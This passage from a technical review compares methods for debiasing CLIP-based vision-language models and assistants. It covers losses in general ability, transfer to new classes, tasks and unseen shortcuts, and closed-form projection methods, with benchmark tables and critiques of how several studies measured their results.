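The mix of training data can also affect how much general ability a model loses. In *FairReason*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two assistants and a language model on mixtures of debiasing and reasoning examples. They recommend about 20% debiasing data with reinforcement learning, which lowered stereotype scores by 10% and kept 88% of the original reasoning accuracy. Raising that share to 100% improved bias benchmark scores by only a few points and badly hurt reasoning. The total amount of data was fixed, so part of that decline may come from training on fewer reasoning examples.

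Large losses seem avoidable with some methods that leave the weights unchanged and alter how the assistant produces each answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, shift the image representation towards other genders or races and combine the resulting predictions. On three assistants, this cut gender bias about occupations by 61% on average and lowered the MMBench score by 0.9 points. Asking the assistants to explain possible biases in the answer options before answering cut bias by about 36% but lowered the score by 8.9 points. Asking them to revise an answer to remove bias barely lowered the score, but bias rose in two of the three assistants.

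*ViD* (2026) changes the attention between image and text. Its effect on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.9. POPE is a good test here because an assistant that had stopped distinguishing yes from no would do badly on it.

Claims that debiasing preserves ability depend on what the researchers measured. Bhosale and colleagues found that their fairness tuning improved text, but they measured this on the medical tasks they had trained for. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (*Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, 2026) debias models that both read and generate images. They estimate bias from how the difference between the model's internal representations of, for example, a man and a woman changes when the occupation changes from "CEO" to "nurse", then remove it by editing or fine-tuning the weights. They report that utility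 holds up, judged by text fluency, image quality and the match between image and prompt. Those measures could miss the kind of damage that the soft prompts did, because an assistant can write fluently and still answer questions wrongly.

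## Does the improvement carry over to other tasks, classes and biases?

Papers use "transfer" and "generalise" for four things. A training recipe may work again when researchers rerun it on another pretrained model. An already trained prompt, adapter or encoder may also help with classes it never saw, with another task such as captioning, or against a bias absent from its training data. Most reported transfer is of the first kind, which is weak evidence for the other three.

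GroupCoOp's evaluation is typical in that it doesn't show how a prompt learned on one task performs on others. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 81% and 88% with each of five CLIP encoders, always higher than the contrastive adapter's, so the method is unlikely to depend on a favorable choice of encoder. But Kim and colleagues trained new prompts for every encoder and tested them on the same four groups of birds. Prompts trained for ResNet-50 can't even be used with ViT-L/14, because the word vectors have 512 entries in the first model and 768 in the second.

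### New classes

A linear probe learns one weight vector per class from images of that class, so it cannot score a class that was missing from training. With a text prompt, a developer can put a new class name after CoOp's trained vectors, and the text encoder turns the result into a class embedding with no further training. Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage of prompts over probes, though every test class in their main experiments also appears in training.

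A learned prompt can score new classes, but it may score them poorly because its vectors were trained to separate the old ones. The 2022 paper that introduced CoCoOp tested this by training a CoOp prompt on half of the classes in a dataset and testing it on the other half, where it did worse on average than a hand-written prompt. CoCoOp generates a different prompt for each image to try to fix this. The tests measured average accuracy, so they don't show how accurate a debiased prompt is on the worst-served group of a new class.

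Group prompts make reuse even harder. A developer who wants to add "parrot" to GroupCoOp's Waterbirds prompts must choose between the vectors for waterbirds and those for landbirds, and neither set was trained on parrots. DPT at least avoids this choice, because it shares one set of vectors between the classes.

Fine-tuned encoders and adapters on the image embedding also accept new class names, because any text embedding can be compared with the changed image embedding. But training may have discarded information that the new classes need. For example, training an adapter to place blond men near blond women does not require it to preserve whether a person wears glasses.

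The closest test of this for debiasing uses search queries instead of classes. In Hirota and colleagues' comparison, the vectors that Berg and colleagues had trained on ten adjectives did little to reduce gender skew for occupations, while the text adapter trained on varied captions worked almost as well for occupations as for adjectives.

### Other tasks

A debiased component can only help a task that uses it, and different tasks take different parts of CLIP.

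| Task | What it takes from CLIP | Where training can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification and image search | final embeddings of both encoders | text prompts, adapters, either encoder |
| Image generation with Stable Diffusion | text encoder | text side only |
| Question answering and captioning, Tiny-LLaVA recipe | second-to-last layer of the image encoder | inside the image encoder |

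The last row excludes most of the methods with the best worst-group scores. An assistant of this kind has no CLIP text encoder, so GroupCoOp and DPT cannot affect it. It also takes its image features from before the final embedding, so it bypasses a contrastive adapter on top of that embedding and, on a ViT, the retrained projection layer. Visual prompts, LoRA and fine-tuning inside the image encoder can affect the assistant.

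A less biased encoder may not give a less biased assistant. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Global to Local* with ten CLIP models, chosen from 29 public versions because they had similar general accuracy but naturally different levels of bias. They joined each one to the same language model, Phi-3, froze both parts, and trained only a two-layer connector between them, using the same captions and question-answer pairs for all ten.

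Ramos and colleagues compared CLIP's bias with that of the assistants built on it, across 28 combinations of bias measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone. The strongest rank correlation was 0.61 ($p$ = 0.06), between CLIP's ethnicity bias and the assistants' skin-tone bias. Most of the others were weak. A CLIP model that retrieved captions better for one gender or skin tone did not reliably produce an assistant that favoured the same group.

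With ten models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold, so the study could have missed a moderate link between encoder bias and assistant bias. It does rule out a strong and consistent link, which weakens the case for debiasing CLIP once and reusing it everywhere.

They attribute this to the ten models converging, since the frozen language model requires every connector to map images into the same space. To test this, they computed the similarity between every pair of images within each model, then compared these similarities across models. The average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

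That measure may exaggerate the convergence. If every pair of images had a cosine similarity between 0.9 and 1 after each connector, the agreement between any two models would be at least 0.994, even when the pairs most alike in one model were the least alike in the other. Subtracting the average similarity first would give a better test.

None of the ten models was debiased, so the study does not directly show what happens to a debiased encoder. Debiasing could remove information that no connector can restore, or the connector could undo the debiasing, which is possible whenever the correction is invertible, as DeAR's generally is. The result probably depends on whether the encoder is debiased before or after the connector is trained. *Interpretable Debiasing* reduced bias by removing gender units from the image encoder's output in a finished LLaVA assistant, whose connector had no chance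 to adapt. A developer who debiases the encoder before training the connector should measure bias again in the finished assistant.

A model's bias on one set of pictures may not predict its bias on another. Ramos and colleagues sorted the images of PHASE, a collection of web photographs of people, into five groups, including sports, music and guitars. For gender, models' bias on the whole collection was clearly related to their bias in only one group, watermarked photographs (a correlation of 0.59). The model that was fourth least biased overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars.

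### Biases absent from training

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether an assistant that unlearns some shortcuts also avoids others. It started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature, such as mistaking a sunny day for a rainy one because someone is holding an umbrella. For each remaining case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, and kept the case if at least one of three assistants was 30 points less accurate with the feature present.

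This left 124 shortcuts, each with one real question and ten synthetic ones. Random guessing would score 40.7% on the real questions, and none of the 15 assistants tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 37.9%. The scores are below chance partly because only questions that had already fooled GPT-4o were selected.

They then trained rank-16 LoRA modules on two of the assistants, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 70% of the shortcuts for training, 10% for validation and the remaining 20% for testing, so the test shortcuts never appeared in training. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five splits, on the real questions about unseen shortcuts and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

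| Training data | Unseen shortcuts, Llama | Unseen shortcuts, Qwen | Ordinary, Llama | Ordinary, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Real shortcut questions | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic shortcut questions | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Synthetic and ordinary | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on the synthetic questions roughly doubled accuracy on shortcuts that the assistants had not seen. Each test split has only about 25 real questions, so one answer changes accuracy by about four points, but the gains of 38 and 43 points are much larger than the noise this causes.

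Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the assistants learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. But the most obvious answer was wrong in every training question, so the assistants may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers. That habit would carry over to new trick questions from the same pipeline but hurt accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is right. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen, which is consistent with this explanation.

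On these figures, fine-tuning makes Qwen more accurate overall only if such traps make up more than about a quarter of the questions, and Llama only if they make up more than 30%. In the source benchmarks, the reviewers attributed 194 errors among 55,911 questions to shortcuts, or about 0.3%. Models weaker than GPT-4o probably make more of these errors, but not a hundred times more.

Yang, Lee and colleagues also tested a written instruction without further training, telling the assistants to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them. Accuracy on all 124 real questions rose from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen. These gains were about a third of those from LoRA. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

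They did not train soft prompts or run full fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that LoRA transfers better than the other families. There is a little similar evidence for prompts. Prompts that Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained on captions balanced by an unrelated attribute still helped the worst gender group on CelebA.

### Methods built to work across tasks

Several researchers argue that prompt tuning, adapters and fine-tuning transfer poorly because they learn from particular data. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no training. It computes the directions in the text space that separate, for example, "male" from "female" and uses a calibrated matrix to project them out of the text embeddings. The method needs the names of the classes and the attribute, but no images. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50,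 Kim and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 74.0%, only three points below CFR, which trains 14.8 million weights, but well below GroupCoOp's 84.9%.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, extend the idea to image embeddings and remove only part of the attribute. GPT-5 first rewrites a query such as "a photo of a doctor" into several male and several female versions. The difference between their average text embeddings gives the attribute direction. An embedding $e$ of length one then splits into a part $e_\parallel$ along that direction, with length $a$, and an orthogonal part $e_\perp$ with length $b$. The debiased embedding is

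$$u = \alpha\,\frac{e_\parallel}{a} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\frac{e_\perp}{b}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the attribute completely, and $\alpha = a$ changes nothing. The method picks the $\alpha$ at which the share of the attribute that remains equals the share of the full projection's damage that it incurs:

$$\frac{\alpha}{a} = \frac{1 - \alpha a - \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,b}{1-b}$$

The left side rises with $\alpha$ and the right side falls, so they meet at one point, which a formula gives directly. For example, when $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, $\alpha$ is 0.24, and the method keeps 40% of the attribute component and does 40% of the damage. For any embedding, it keeps between 38% and 50% of the component, so it never removes more than about 62%.

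The "utility guarantee" in the title is a bound on how much the similarity between an image and a text can change, but it is too loose to protect a classifier. Even if the attribute component has a length of only 0.1 in both embeddings, the bound allows the similarity to change by 0.12, and a change of 0.02 is enough to multiply CLIP's odds between two classes by more than seven. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover accuracy or recall.

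The measured results are better than the bound suggests. The table shows image-search results for CLIP ViT-L/14. Recall@5 measures search quality, and lower skew is better. The skew is for gender on Flickr30K and for combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO.

| Method | Flickr30K, recall@5 | Flickr30K, MaxSkew@1000 | COCO, recall@5 | COCO, MaxSkew@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.0 | 0.203 | 83.8 | 0.134 |
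| Berg and colleagues' prompts | 87.2 | 0.129 | 77.2 | 0.128 |
| Deleting gendered dimensions | 87.7 | 0.117 | 76.1 | 0.099 |
| Projection by Chuang and colleagues | 84.4 | 0.141 | 74.5 | 0.136 |
| Closed form | 90.4 | 0.118 | 81.1 | 0.101 |

The closed-form method matches the best baseline on skew and loses much less recall than any of the others. Deleting dimensions is just as fair but less useful, perhaps because, as Zhao, Li and colleagues write in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, single dimensions mix the attribute with other features.

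Lian and colleagues argue that methods trained on face collections do badly on photographs of whole people in varied scenes. The Flickr30K column only partly supports this, because prompts trained on cropped faces still cut skew there by 36%. On COCO they cut it by only 4%, but that test can't separate methods well. It measures skew in the top 1,000 results from a set of 1,368 image-text pairs, so most of the images appear whatever the model does, and no method can produce a skew above about 0.31.

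DeAR cut gender skew far more on the face images of FairFace than on the everyday scenes of PATA. *CABIN* (Pang et al., 2025) addresses this problem by training its correction on general image-text pairs instead of faces. The trained method in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reduced bias both on images like its training data and on different ones, and lost less than one point of zero-shot accuracy and recall.

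The closed-form method also carries over to image generation. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and prompts for 34 occupations, the average gender imbalance fell from the equivalent of an 84:16 split to 78:22, about the same as with Hirota and colleagues' text adapter. On the five hardest prompts that named a gender, 74.6% of the images matched it, against 75.4% for the original model and 53.4% for full projection.

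The gains in classification are small. On FACET, a set of full-body photographs sorted into 18 occupations, the largest difference in recall between men and women for any occupation fell from 49.8 to 47.5 points. The experiments support the claim that training adds little against stereotypes in search, but they include no group-robust prompts or contrastive adapter, so they don't support the same claim about shortcuts in classification.

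A second method built for many tasks was compared with the contrastive adapter. *Target Bias Is All You Need* (Jang, Jung and Wang, 2025) argues that task-specific debiasing overfits its labelled data. It replaces the labels with a large set of unlabelled images and a "bias corpus", a list of words for the attribute that GPT-3.5 writes. For gender, the corpus has 72 entries, such as "uncle" and "aunt". Three small adapters then split each image embedding into a biased part and a neutral part, guided by how similarly the images and the words are arranged in their respective spaces. The method requires training, but no labels for the task or the attribute.

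These are the Waterbirds results in the supplementary material of *Target Bias Is All You Need*, as worst-group accuracy with the average in brackets:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 32.1 (92.3) | 45.5 (90.8) |
| Plain adapter | 46.4 (86.5) | 70.9 (92.6) |
| Projection by Chuang and colleagues | 69.8 (77.9) | 64.2 (86.9) |
| Bias corpus | 50.0 (72.5) | 66.6 (84.6) |
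| Contrastive adapter | 79.7 (81.7) | 85.4 (92.5) |

The contrastive adapter beats the bias-corpus method by 19 to 30 points on the worst group and has a higher average. Its lead may be slightly inflated, because the test used 1,199 images, the size of the standard validation set, and Jang and colleagues chose the adapter's stopping point on validation data. With ResNet-50, the projection that needs no training also beat the bias-corpus method by almost 20 points. The advantage of the bias-corpus method is that its debiased model can be reused for other tasks. Jang and colleagues used the same kind of debiased CLIP in an image editor and asked for "a smiling engineer with curly hair". The original CLIP tended to change the person's gender, while the debiased one kept it. They show this with example pictures but no measurements.

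### The family with the most evidence

Adapters, including LoRA, have the best evidence of transfer. LoRA's improvement carried over to unseen shortcuts in two assistants, and a text adapter's carried over to new search queries and to image generation. But different researchers trained these modules for different purposes, and none of them is among the adapters with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. For prompts, the improvement partly carried over in one case, to search on new photographs. Evidence for fully fine-tuned encoders is even scarcer, apart from the backgrounds that Zaazou and Thomas deliberately varied.

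*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) is the broadest comparison of all three families under changed conditions, but it does not measure group bias. Chen, Gu and colleagues adapted a CLIP encoder joined to a small language model in 11 ways, then damaged the test inputs with 96 image corruptions, such as blur and snow, and 87 text corruptions, such as typos. Their main measure, relative robustness, is accuracy on damaged inputs divided by accuracy on clean ones.

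They conclude that adapters are often more robust than full fine-tuning at similar clean accuracy. Multiplying relative robustness by clean accuracy gives the accuracy a user would see, and on images, ranking the methods by that accuracy gives a different order. The table gives this accuracy for two question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and GQA, at the highest level of damage.

| Method | Weights trained | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, damaged images | GQA, clean | GQA, damaged images |
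|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 66.8 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 49.1 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 4.2% | 65.4 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 44.7 |
| One LoRA for all tasks | 5.9% | 65.3 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 43.9 |
| One LoRA per task | 17.7% | 65.4 | 55.5 | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| One soft prompt for all tasks | 2.0% | 44.0 | not reported | 37.5 | not reported |

Full fine-tuning was the most accurate on damaged images in both datasets. With damaged text, the adapter was more accurate on VQAv2, at 50.7% against 49.2%. Soft prompts were so inaccurate on clean questions that Chen and colleagues left out their robustness scores.

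Training on more data raised clean accuracy, but relative robustness tended to fall. All the methods did poorly on radiology images, which appeared in neither pretraining nor adaptation. Adapters did relatively well on them, while full fine-tuning was weak with one language model and second best with the other. On the three datasets that pair images with text, the methods kept more than half of their accuracy when every image was replaced with a blank one, so the language model's guesses account for much of these scores.
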